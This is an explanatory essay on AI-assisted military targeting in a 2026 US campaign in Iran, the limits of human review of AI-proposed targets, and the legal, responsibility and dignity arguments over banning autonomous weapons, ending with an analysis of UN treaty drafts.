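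The United States used AI on a large scale when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, and Anthropic's AI model Claude, according to a Washington Post report described in The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). The Post's original report said that the system had suggested "hundreds of targets", according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. Some later accounts say that AI identified nearly 1,000 targets that day, including InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of another Post article. But 1,000 seems to be the number of targets struck, and AI may have proposed only some of them. The Decoder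 also reports, citing the Guardian, that the system recommends weapons and assesses the legal grounds for a strike.

Neither the number of people who reviewed targets nor the time they spent on each is public. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but twenty reviewers working around the clock could spend 29 minutes on each target, and planners may have checked many targets before the war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former American official, as saying that the time for review is "exceedingly small". Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, says that AI has cut some processes from hours or days to seconds (The Washington Institute, *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*), but that commanders still make the final decision.

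Staff numbers matter as much as speed. Kahn and colleagues write that before the war, an Army unit of 20 people using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. An army could use the time this saves to check targets more carefully, or it could cut staff and strike more targets.

The worst known error of the campaign came on its first day, when missiles hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's count. The Pentagon has not released its findings. Officials told American media that the site had been listed as military for years, although satellite images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of this reporting, says that an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was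 not linked to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

If this account is right, some staff made an error of omission by taking the lack of a warning to mean the data was sound. Kahn and colleagues could not test for such errors. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, overstates AI's role, since the article also lists old imagery and staffing cuts among the causes. Even with an hour to check, a reviewer who had only the main database would have seen a military site.

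### What a reviewer adds

A rule requiring a person to approve every strike could permit everything described in Gaza and Iran, as long as someone approved each one. A treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover Lavender and Maven, because they are decision-support systems. The UN draft contained a possible remedy, a clause requiring people to check AI-identified targets before a strike, but it was among the provisions removed during American and Russian edits in September 2026, according to InternetUA.

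Suppose software proposes 100 targets, 10 of which are wrong, and a human reviewer rejects three of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones. The review prevents three wrongful attacks, but the reviewer still approves 97 strikes, of which seven, or 7.2 percent, are wrong. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions about the review.

| Type of review | Wrong targets caught | Correct targets rejected | Strikes approved | Wrong strikes | Share wrong |
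|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Overloaded reviewer | 1 | 0 | 99 | 9 | 9.1% |
| Quick look at the software's data | 3 | 0 | 97 | 7 | 7.2% |
| More time with the same data | 5 | 0 | 95 | 5 | 5.3% |
| More time and an independent source | 8 | 0 | 92 | 2 | 2.2% |
| Independent source, overcautious reviewer | 8 | 18 | 74 | 2 | 2.7% |

More time helps a reviewer catch only errors that are visible in the data, such as a mistyped coordinate. The reviewer needs a recent picture or a second database to discover that a barracks has become a school. Adding reviewers has the same limit. If two reviewers each miss 70 percent of the errors for unrelated reasons, together they miss 49 percent, and about five of ten wrong strikes remain. If both miss the same errors because they are using the same outdated file, seven remain.

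Workload can cancel out these gains. In an eight-hour shift, one reviewer has almost five minutes for each of 100 targets but only 29 seconds for each of 1,000. If a careful check takes 20 minutes, 1,000 targets require about 42 shifts. Better software doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If a new version halves the error rate to 5 percent but proposes 1,000 targets, and the reviewer still catches three errors in ten, 35 wrong strikes remain, five times as many as before.

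An overcautious reviewer also causes problems. In the last row, the reviewer rejects a fifth of the legitimate targets, and commanders would probably press for quicker approvals. Judging whether human review works therefore requires knowing both how many wrong targets reviewers catch and how many legitimate ones they reject, and the public accounts of Lavender and Maven include neither figure.

### Too fast to approve, too far to supervise

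Some attacks leave no time for a person to approve every shot. Hawley, who criticizes the Patriot, accepts that intercepting ballistic missiles is too fast and complicated for a person to control each step, especially if many arrive together. If 12 missiles arrive within a minute, an operator who needs ten seconds to judge each one can judge only six, and requiring approval for every shot would let the other six through.

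The Patriot units faced a version of this problem after the second shootdown. The US Air Force, which had operational control over them, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Permission would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile, so in Hawley's view the order effectively removed the Patriots from combat. It prevented further friendly fire, but the troops were lucky that no more ballistic missiles came.

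In such cases people can control the weapon only through limits they set beforehand, including limits on what else may fly nearby. For example, the Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. A corridor would have protected the Tornado even with its broken radio equipment, as long as the Patriot's crew and software did not fire on aircraft inside it.

Supervision also fails if the supervisor loses contact with the weapon. When jamming cuts the link, a weapon with a human on the loop becomes one with a human out of the loop, so its designers have to decide in advance whether it will then abort or continue. Aborting keeps people in control but lets an enemy defeat the weapon with a jammer. If it continues, nobody can correct a mistake. Terminal guidance, in which the weapon steers itself to a target a person has already chosen, is a possible compromise, but nobody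 could call off the strike if civilians appeared.

### People make mistakes without AI

Human judgement has also caused disasters when the machine was right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a report on air-defence systems, examines this case, the Patriot shootdowns, and the shooting down of two other airliners, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner in 2020.

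Experienced people can also be wrong when all their information agrees. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and a machine-gun team reported enemy movement. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions, but he wants people to keep making lethal decisions in close combat because they can infer what someone intends. The incident is better evidence that AI might help than that people should keep making these decisions.

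Disasters like these suggest that people and software can fail for the same reason. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that copies existing procedures can speed up this kind of error. The disasters can't establish whether people or machines are more reliable, because nobody has counted the decisions that went right.

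### Training, interfaces and pace

As a result of the 2003 inquiries, Patriot crews now practise situations like the two shootdowns and learn to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, that it still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script. He recommends training on difficult cases that force crews to think, and giving them enough time in the job to learn when to trust the system. The cadets' results are consistent with this advice but don't prove that training made the difference.

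Interfaces can help by making the reviewer form a view before seeing the computer's. They could also show how old each piece of intelligence is and require a second source before approval. Kahn and colleagues cite research that supports designs that prompt people to verify the output independently. According to that research, explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding. After Minab, Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This should help if the software compares the file with recent images or separate databases, but it will repeat any error in the file if that is all it reads.

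An army could also test its reviewers by planting known errors in exercises and counting how many they catch. Lewis argues that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results after a strike. Without such checks, an army can't know whether a new tool has made its targeting better or worse.

The most direct way to prevent overload is for a commander to cap the number of targets each reviewer handles in an hour, so that faster software would require more reviewers. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Gault that people trust machines more when they are tired, stressed or rushed, as soldiers usually are. Armies will resist a cap for targets that move, such as a missile launcher that may be gone in ten minutes. They have much less reason to object when the target is a building. The site in Minab had been on file for years, so planners had plenty of time to look at a new photograph before the war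 began.

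## What is the case for a ban, and what is the case against it?

Supporters of a ban believe that armies should not have certain autonomous weapons, even with well-trained operators and close supervision. They argue that machines cannot apply the law of armed conflict, that nobody can fairly be blamed for what such weapons do, and that killing people because they match a sensor pattern violates their dignity. Opponents reply that autonomous weapons might eventually kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, and that existing law forbids the attacks people fear. The case for a ban is much stronger for weapons that target people than for those that shoot down missiles.

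### What supporters want to ban

The campaign began in November 2012, when Human Rights Watch (2012) called for a pre-emptive ban on all "fully autonomous weapons" in its report *Losing Humanity*. The next year, the American law professors Anderson and Waxman objected in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this ban would cover even the development of such weapons.

Human Rights Watch has since narrowed its demand. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), it proposes a treaty that bans autonomous weapons if they target people or by their nature operate without meaningful human control. Other autonomous weapons would stay legal under rules that keep people in control. The ICRC's proposal would also allow ships' missile defences such as the Phalanx, so a person can support "a ban" without objecting to these systems. Some of the best-known arguments against a ban are replies to the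 original, wider demand.

### Can machines apply the law?

The legal argument runs as follows:

1. Every attack must comply with international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and anyone who has surrendered or is defenceless.
2. Telling whether the law protects a particular person takes human judgement about intentions and circumstances, which software cannot reliably reproduce.
3. Weapons that choose human targets by themselves will therefore attack people whom the law protects, so states should ban them.

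The ICRC gives examples of what the software would have to work out. The law still protects a civilian who carries stolen weapons out of a military base to keep or sell them. If he is taking them to the enemy, he is a lawful target while he does so. A camera would record the same scene in both cases. Surrender has no agreed signal. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A wounded soldier may lie still, wave incoherently in pain or crawl towards the enemy's lines for treatment.

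Repeated mistakes of this kind could also violate a separate legal rule against denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC argues that an army might break this rule if it used a swarm that could not recognise surrender or injury, because the swarm would keep striking soldiers who were already out of the fight.

Opponents answer that supporters of a ban are comparing machines with an ideal soldier. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than people do, and Anderson and Waxman make a similar case. Soldiers misjudge targets because their senses are limited, and they sometimes kill out of fear, panic or vengeance. A machine has none of these emotions, and its owners can accept losing it, so it can hold its fire until the target is more certain.

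A simple model shows how much waiting could help. Suppose a guard at a checkpoint must decide whether to shoot the driver of a car that has not stopped. If the driver is a suicide bomber and the guard holds fire, the guard dies. If the driver is a confused civilian and the guard shoots, the driver dies. To minimise the expected harm, the guard should shoot only if

chance of an attack > harm of a wrongful shot ÷ (harm of a wrongful shot + harm of wrongly holding fire)

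A soldier guarding a checkpoint who values their own life and an approaching person's life equally would shoot if the chance of an attack were above 50 percent. If a robot guards the checkpoint alone, and its owners value it at a hundredth of a life, that threshold rises to 99 percent. At a 60 percent chance of an attack, the soldier would therefore shoot, while the robot would wait.

This is a good argument for taking soldiers out of danger, but a remotely operated gun does that too. Its operator is as safe as the robot's owners and can wait as long as the robot can. Autonomy adds a benefit only if jamming cuts the link or there is no time for a person to decide. An army also chooses the threshold, as Anderson and Waxman acknowledge. If it told its robots to fire at 60 percent, they would act like the frightened guard at every checkpoint. And the calculation is useless if the software misjudges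 the chance.

Anderson and Waxman think designers can avoid the hardest judgements at first. Early weapons could follow strict rules, such as never firing when anyone is within a certain distance of the target. They could also fight only other machines, or work in places with few civilians, such as under the sea. This approach is persuasive for weapons that attack radars or missiles, but it doesn't help with weapons that target people, because there is always a person at the target.

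Another objection is that an artillery shell can't recognise surrender either. Additional Protocol I protects people whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as out of the fight, and a gun crew many kilometres away may have no way of knowing that someone has surrendered. But the crew chooses where the shell lands and fires it within moments of deciding. A drone that searches for people may find someone who surrendered an hour after launch, fly close enough to film their raised hands, and strike anyway. Its user would struggle to argue that nobody should have recognised the surrender.

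The weakest part of the legal argument for a ban is the prediction that machines will never be able to make the judgements the law requires. Anderson and Waxman called this prediction unjustified in 2013, when research into autonomous decision-making was only a couple of decades old. Human Rights Watch still thinks it implausible that autonomous weapons could ever make those judgements. Software has become much better at interpreting images since 2013, and a ban justified only by the software's failings would lose support as the software improved.

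The ICRC replies that the law places duties on people, such as "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and that they can't delegate the judgement of whether an attack is lawful to a machine, however good the technology is. Opponents can answer that a commander who has tested a weapon and restricts its use is making that judgement. The two sides then disagree about how much a commander must know before launch. A commander may be able to know enough to use a weapon that targets warships, since a warship remains a lawful target. But a person's legal status can change within seconds, so no amount of knowledge at launch seems enough for a weapon that targets people.

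The legal argument is even stronger for policing, where lethal force must be a last resort. Human Rights Watch points out that police officers are supposed to try persuasion and negotiation first, which an armed machine could not do the way a person can. Someone facing a robot might also behave strangely out of fear, and the software might misclassify this as a threat.

Autonomous weapons could also make more errors with some groups of people than with others. Human Rights Watch cites a study of three commercial programs that identified people's gender. All three were wrong at most 0.8 percent of the time for light-skinned men. For darker-skinned women, one was wrong more than 20 percent of the time and the other two more than 34 percent. A program can therefore do well on average but very poorly for one group, which matters for anyone testing a weapon before its use abroad. The figures don't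 predict how often a weapon would make mistakes, because these programs were not weapons and software has improved since.

### Who answers for a wrongful killing?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that people would normally call a war crime. His argument can be put this way:

1. An army may use a weapon only if somebody can fairly bear responsibility for the wrongful deaths it causes.
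2. The designers can't, because they built the machine to make its own choices. The commander can't, because he or she doesn't control those choices. The machine can't, because nobody can punish it.
3. Armies may therefore not use such weapons.

Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls Sparrow's version the classic statement of the problem and quotes its central passage. Sparrow accepts that an army could simply decide to blame the officer who ordered the weapon's use, but says that officers would then sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control".

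Several philosophers reject this argument. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that the military chain of command already divides responsibility among many people and could do so for autonomous weapons too. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* calls the argument incoherent, because critics treat the weapon as making genuine decisions while denying that it is responsible for them. That criticism applies especially well to today's drones. A drone that mistakes a harvester for a gun has made an error that its makers could have measured, rather than exercising a will of its own.

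Anderson and Waxman add that prosecuting individuals is only one of many ways to enforce the laws of war. In their view, the law protects people best when it binds a whole side, through its planning, its rules for opening fire and its weapons reviews. They think it would be wrong to give up a weapon that saved lives just so that there was always a person to blame. Autonomy could make some decisions easier to examine afterwards, since programmers must write in code the value judgements that soldiers make in their heads.

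Sparrow also overlooks that a commander can be blamed for the launch itself. Suppose a commander releases drones to attack trucks on a road that refugees are using, and one of them destroys a truck full of civilians. The commander didn't choose that truck, but anyone could have foreseen the result, so it is fair to blame the commander for recklessness. Blame is harder to assign when a commander stays within every limit set by testing and the drones still kill civilians because the software fails in a way no test revealed. Perhaps nobody did wrong in that case, but the same is true when a guided bomb malfunctions, and people don't usually conclude that guided bombs should be illegal. The responsibility argument is therefore strongest against weapons that behave unpredictably so often that killings for which nobody is to blame would become routine. It supports the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons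 whose effects users cannot understand and predict, but not a ban on all autonomous weapons.

Even if someone is morally to blame for what an autonomous weapon does, it may be hard to convict them. Human Rights Watch expects prosecutors to struggle to convict an operator for the unpredictable behaviour of a machine they couldn't understand. It also sees legal obstacles to holding programmers and developers liable under civil law. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the law of war crimes relies on human intent, so it is hard to apply when a drone picks its own target and nobody is watching. He thinks current treaty proposals don't address this case, and he wants enforceable obligations for states that deploy unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that develop them.

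His remedy could narrow the gap without a ban. If governments and manufacturers had to compensate victims, they would have a reason to test weapons more thoroughly. But compensation might not deter an officer the way the threat of prison does, and it would have little effect on an armed group with no assets or functioning courts. Human Rights Watch warned in 2012 that a lack of accountability would weaken the law's power to deter future violations, and making companies liable only partly addresses that concern.

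### Killing people as data

The dignity argument would still apply to a weapon that never made a mistake, because it concerns the way a person comes to be killed:

1. Every person has an inherent worth, which anyone who intends to kill them must take into account, even if they are a lawful target.
2. Only somebody who understands the value of a life can do this.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects a person, software matches sensor readings to a target profile, and nobody who understands the value of that life considers its loss.
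4. The killing is therefore wrong, even if it is otherwise lawful.

*A Hazard to Human Rights* traces this argument to Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, and the philosopher Peter Asaro. Heyns told the UN Human Rights Council in 2013 that a human being must decide to use lethal force and bear moral responsibility for each life lost. He wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have this power over people. Asaro, an early advocate of a ban, argues that people understand what a life is worth because they have lost others and will die themselves.

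By 2016, Sparrow had moved from an argument about responsibility to a related one about respect. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), he concedes that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in some circumstances is better than critics usually admit, but argues that the weapons still fail to show enemy soldiers respect. The usual objection is that older weapons already kill people without considering them as individuals. A gun crew that shells a trench 20 kilometres away knows nothing about the soldiers inside. A reply, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is an illusion.

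Shelling a trench differs somewhat from sending a drone to search a district for soldiers. Whoever orders the shelling chooses that trench and that time, and can call it off on seeing a white flag, while whoever sends the drone chooses only a type of target and an area. But the difference is small if a commander has just watched the trench and sends an autonomous drone to attack whoever is in it. The argument is therefore stronger against long searches over wide areas than against autonomous weapons in general.

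Most states have banned landmines that target people, so landmines are a poor example for opponents of a ban to use. According to the ICRC, states banned these mines because of their indiscriminate effects, so they are not a clear precedent for the dignity argument either.

Opponents can object that putting dignity first could mean more civilian deaths. Suppose soldiers clearing a building would kill ten civilians by mistake and machines would kill only four. Anyone who treats the dignity argument as an absolute rule would still have to send the soldiers, even though six more civilians would die. Supporters may accept this result, just as many people think torture is wrong even when it would save lives. Anderson and Waxman reject it because they think an attack should be judged morally by how well the attacker follows the law, and that it makes no deep difference whether the attacker is a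 person or a machine. They also admit that people either accept the principle behind the dignity argument or don't.

No experiment could settle this disagreement, but the example assumes a machine that nobody has demonstrated. Until someone demonstrates one, a government can respect the dignity argument without sacrificing civilian lives.

Human Rights Watch also argues that machines lack the compassion that leads people to hold fire even when the law would let them shoot. It cites a retired US Army Ranger who studied killing in war and found that most men strongly resist killing others. This argument is about how many people die, so evidence could support or refute it. Arkin makes the opposite argument about emotions. They lead some soldiers to show mercy and others to commit massacres, and nobody has reliable figures on which effect is larger.

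### How far the arguments reach

The three arguments apply with very different force to different weapons, as this assessment shows.

| Weapon | Machines can't apply the law | Nobody can take the blame | Killing people as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles | Weak, as its targets are plainly attacking | Weak, as an operator supervises it | Does not apply |
| Munition that hunts radars | Moderate, as civilians may be nearby | Weak if its user sets tight limits | Moderate, as a crew may die |
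| Drone that hunts military trucks | Strong, as similar trucks carry civilians | Moderate | Moderate, as people are inside |
| Drone that hunts people | Very strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Swarm that nobody can predict | Very strong | Strong | Depends on its targets |

Only the last two weapons face strong objections on at least two grounds regardless of the circumstances. They roughly match the two groups the ICRC wants to ban. Limits on targets, place and time could resolve many of the objections to the other weapons.

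There are good precedents for banning autonomous weapons that target people but not those that target objects. States have banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, and lasers designed to blind people but not lasers that damage equipment. The ICRC notes that these bans have not stopped armies from developing similar technology for use against objects. This should reassure governments that fear a ban would end a whole field of research.

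But dignity alone cannot justify drawing the line there. An autonomous weapon that targets tanks also kills the crew inside, and nobody considers those soldiers as individuals. Anyone who relies on dignity must either support a wider ban or accept the line as a compromise. The legal argument is a better justification for the line, because software can identify a tank more easily than it can judge a person's intentions, and a tank rarely becomes a civilian object while the weapon is searching.

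### Why add a rule if unlawful attacks are already illegal?

Existing law forbids indiscriminate weapons, attacks on civilians and attacks on soldiers who have surrendered. Supporters of a ban also want to forbid a type of weapon outright instead of assessing each use.

One argument for a ban is that it would be clearer than the existing general rules. The ICRC thinks that thorough weapons reviews should already lead to many of the limits it proposes. But each state does its own reviews, and states disagree about what the law requires, so two governments could examine the same drone and reach opposite conclusions. When design begins, an engineer can already apply a rule against weapons that target people, but the general rules depend on facts about a particular attack, which nobody has at that stage.

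States have already tried detailed regulation for landmines. A CCW protocol restricted them in 1980, and a stricter version in 1996 required fencing, monitoring and limits on how long some mines stayed active. In 1997, most states decided that this was not enough and banned anti-personnel mines. This is the best historical evidence for a categorical rule, but regulation may work better for small drones because they run out of power within hours, whereas a mine can kill a farmer decades after a war.

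Supporters also hope that a ban would stigmatize autonomous weapons. A complaint that an army used a lawful weapon unlawfully often ends in an argument about the facts. If the weapon itself is illegal, soldiers, suppliers and investors know to avoid it. According to the ICRC, the number of mine victims has fallen greatly since the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, even though some military powers have refused to give up their mines before potential enemies do. Other causes, such as mine clearance, probably contributed to the fall.

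The most urgent reason for a ban is timing. The ICRC argues that the most successful bans, such as those on certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995, came before armies had used the weapons, so nobody had to give up something they relied on. Anderson and Waxman read the history differently, noting that early prohibitions on submarines and military aircraft eroded once these proved useful, while the ban on poison gas has held up fairly well. The example of blinding lasers doesn't clearly support either side, because the Pentagon's lawyers rejected such weapons in the 1990s after an ordinary legal review. Bans seem to last best where armies expect to gain little from the weapon. Armies want drones that choose their own targets because they can fly past jammers, which is a bad sign for a ban on them.

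UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric focused on timing in a joint appeal on 25 August 2026, three years after they first called for new rules in the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General*. In the new appeal, which the ICRC published in full, they wrote that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line" by letting machines target people on their own. They urged states to decide at the CCW's review conference that November to negotiate a binding treaty, and warned that responsibility for errors and violations was becoming harder to establish. They asked for prohibitions and restrictions, but the appeal "stops short of calling for a blanket ban", according to Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026).

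If the Ukrainian drone maker's account of the attack near Bakhmut is true, someone had already used an autonomous weapon against people two years earlier. In its December 2025 paper, the ICRC still wrote that a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would be in line with present practice, because armies were using autonomous weapons against objects. This matters for the argument from timing, because each confirmed attack on people would make a ban look less like a precaution and more like a demand for disarmament. The set of elements before the CCW's expert group in August 2026 contained no such ban, and the ICRC said the omission would significantly undermine the set's effectiveness.

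### The case for relying on existing law

Anderson and Waxman think governments should use the law of armed conflict to shape autonomous weapons from the start of development, rather than wait and see. But they think a treaty is the wrong way to do this.

Their main practical objection to a ban is that automation advances in small steps. They imagine a robot that scouts for infantry in a town. At first it reports armed people to a soldier, who decides whether to fire. A later version attacks unless the soldier vetoes it. A third version asks for approval only if it predicts civilian harm above a set level. States would struggle to agree on which step should make the robot illegal, and a treaty that specified one might soon be out of date.

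However, treaties often set a cutoff on a gradual scale. The 1868 declaration banned certain exploding projectiles below 400 grams. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if they meet several other conditions. Neither number marks a natural boundary, but manufacturers can use both to work out what is legal. The objection was also stronger in 2013, when governments knew much less about how these weapons would work. Several of the designs that Anderson and Waxman described as future possibilities are now in use or being tested.

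Some opponents also fear that a ban would lead to more deaths by preventing the development of more precise weapons. *Armed Robots*, in The New Republic, called it "especially pernicious" to ban research before anyone knew its benefits. The US government made a similar argument at the UN talks in 2018, in a working paper on the technology's humanitarian benefits. Its examples included munitions that disarm themselves and software that makes commanders more aware of civilians.

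Most of these benefits would still be possible under the bans that Human Rights Watch and the ICRC now propose. An army could still develop self-disarming munitions, software that detects civilians, and autonomous weapons that attack tanks precisely. The scouting robot could still find a sniper and fire if a soldier approved. A ban on autonomous anti-personnel weapons would prevent a humanitarian gain only if a machine could identify human targets better than a person could, and there was no time or radio link to get a person's approval. That could happen, but the loss would be much smaller than the one Anderson and Waxman had in mind when they criticised a ban on all fully autonomous weapons.

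Precision may also make leaders more willing to start wars, since they would expect fewer deaths. Anderson and Waxman reject this as a reason for a ban. They argue that withholding safer weapons to restrain politicians uses soldiers and civilians as hostages. Some wars are also necessary to stop aggression or atrocities. Their moral point is hard to dismiss if a weapon protects civilians, but it doesn't show that the weapons would reduce total deaths.

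Opponents of a ban also worry that law-abiding countries would put themselves at a disadvantage. Anderson and Waxman expected the states most likely to build these weapons to ignore a treaty. They thought somebody, perhaps in China or Russia, would sell a weapon that attacks anyone who is shooting, without regard for civilians nearby. They wrote that "autonomous and unlawful is easy", while a lawful weapon for the most difficult surroundings is hard to build.

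But this disadvantage exists even without a ban, because a law-abiding army already can't use such a weapon under existing law. A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would take away only the ones the army could have used lawfully, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations. The army could still use autonomous defences against enemy drones. A ban on all autonomous weapons would be much more dangerous for the countries that complied, because it would remove those defences too.

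Anderson and Waxman want governments to develop national standards, share good practice and gradually agree on how the law applies, instead of adopting a treaty. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, has proposed that the United States lead in writing a manual on the law of armed conflict and autonomous weapons, instead of regulation or a ban. Such measures are easier to update than a treaty, and countries that would never sign a treaty may still follow them.

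A government can also abandon its own standards quickly. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI "apparently removed" the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement. That requirement had been central to the American alternative to a treaty since 2012. The next month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the AI company Anthropic, which refuses to support fully autonomous weapons, be labelled a "supply chain risk". Its competitor OpenAI then agreed that the military could put its products to "any lawful use". The limits in such a contract depend on what existing law forbids, and governments still disagree about what it forbids for autonomous weapons.

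## What would a treaty prohibit, and what would it allow?

Nearly every proposed treaty design would let a warship shoot down incoming missiles automatically. The designs differ most over drones that hunt people. The ICRC would ban these drones outright, while the UN drafts of 2025 and 2026 would let an army keep them and use them wherever the law of armed conflict already allows. The GGE agreed on a set of rules in September 2026, but by then the text had lost several safeguards, including its only clause against making or transferring unlawful autonomous weapons.

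### Four designs

A full ban would forbid every weapon that selects and engages targets by itself, but few people now propose one. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called LAWS "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant" since 2018, but in 2023 he asked states for a narrower ban. According to *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), it would prohibit LAWS that function without human control or oversight and that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. If a weapon must meet both conditions, this ban would cover only weapons that are already unlawful to use.

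A two-tier treaty would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Such treaties could differ greatly depending on which weapons negotiators put in the prohibited tier. They could list only weapons that existing law rules out, or add weapons that armies may lawfully use today. This helps explain why governments that disagree about new law can support the same approach. On 3 September 2026, Switzerland's delegate told the GGE that he would check whether its text kept clear prohibitions of some systems and effective regulation of others. The American delegate applied the same test and thought the text did well on this point, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session. He was mainly concerned that the text should state existing law correctly and make clear where it went further.

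The ICRC wants the prohibited tier to include new law. In August 2026 it proposed a ban on developing and using LAWS that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The quoted phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 mine ban treaty. The ban would apply to weapons "designed or used" in this way, so an army couldn't evade it by buying a drone built to find vehicles and giving it software that finds people.

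The ICRC would also restrict all other LAWS to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships. That would rule out attacks on a bus that soldiers have borrowed, which may be carrying civilians again when the weapon strikes. For weapons with unpredictable effects, the ICRC mostly wanted to keep clauses already in the draft.

Russia and Turkey would go no further than existing law. On 8 September 2026, Russia's delegate said he saw no convincing case for additional prohibitions or restrictions, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. Even restating existing law would be hard, because states haven't all accepted the same law. Turkey, for example, is not a party to Additional Protocol I. Its delegate said for the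 record that the clauses with "must" in the GGE's report apply to each state only within its existing obligations, according to the same transcript.

A restatement could still be useful. Austria's delegate warned on 8 September that many separate national interpretations could undermine international law, and an agreed text would at least give military lawyers in different countries the same starting point. But a text that only restated existing rules would settle few of the disputes about what those rules require of autonomous weapons. The ICRC argued in March 2026 that the text should also explain how the rules apply to these weapons and add specific measures (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Pakistan's delegate thought states should judge a safeguard by whether it meets present-day challenges, even if its wording is new to IHL.

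### The December 2025 draft, part by part

The GGE on LAWS rolling text of 18 December 2025 has five parts and a two-tier design. It first characterises a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person has set the parameters of its targets, so an army couldn't escape the rules by specifying a model of tank before launch. It also counts if its user only wants to destroy equipment or injure people. States may later exclude certain types of system, which would be one way to exempt missile defences.

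The next part sets out general principles, including that IHL imposes obligations on states and people, "not on machines". The prohibitions come next, and they restate two rules that already apply to every weapon. Nobody may use LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate, that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, or that are otherwise incapable of lawful use, and nobody may use LAWS to attack civilians.

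The ban on using LAWS whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit is more specific to autonomy, and whether it applies depends on the circumstances of use. This ban also follows existing law, according to the draft itself, which requires users to limit the effects only "as required by IHL". The November 2024 version went further and banned LAWS without human control outright, according to Digital Watch. By December 2025, the draft had replaced this outright ban with measures that states "should" take.

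Those measures make up most of the regulated tier. The most important one limits the scale of an operation, including the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that LAWS can carry out on their own. The draft contains no figures, and it doesn't fully settle whether the limit on engagements applies to the whole attack or to each weapon, though "scale of the operation" suggests the whole attack. If it applied to each weapon, an army could launch 1,000 drones with one warhead each and still comply with a limit of one engagement.

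Another measure would stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including by learning in flight. A drone sent to find tanks in one valley could not start looking for trucks in the next. In September 2026 Turkey's delegate interpreted a similar clause as permitting autonomous functions within parameters that a person had authorised, including for "self-protection". If self-protection includes shooting back, a person could authorise a drone in advance to attack whoever fires at it, whether that is a soldier, a police officer or a frightened farmer.

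States should also make sure that people can deactivate LAWS in time "and/or" that the weapons can destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of "and/or", a munition that nobody can deactivate after launch would satisfy this measure if it destroyed itself when its fuel ran out. Self-destruction would keep it from lying in a field for years like a landmine, but it wouldn't protect a family that stops beside the target during the search.

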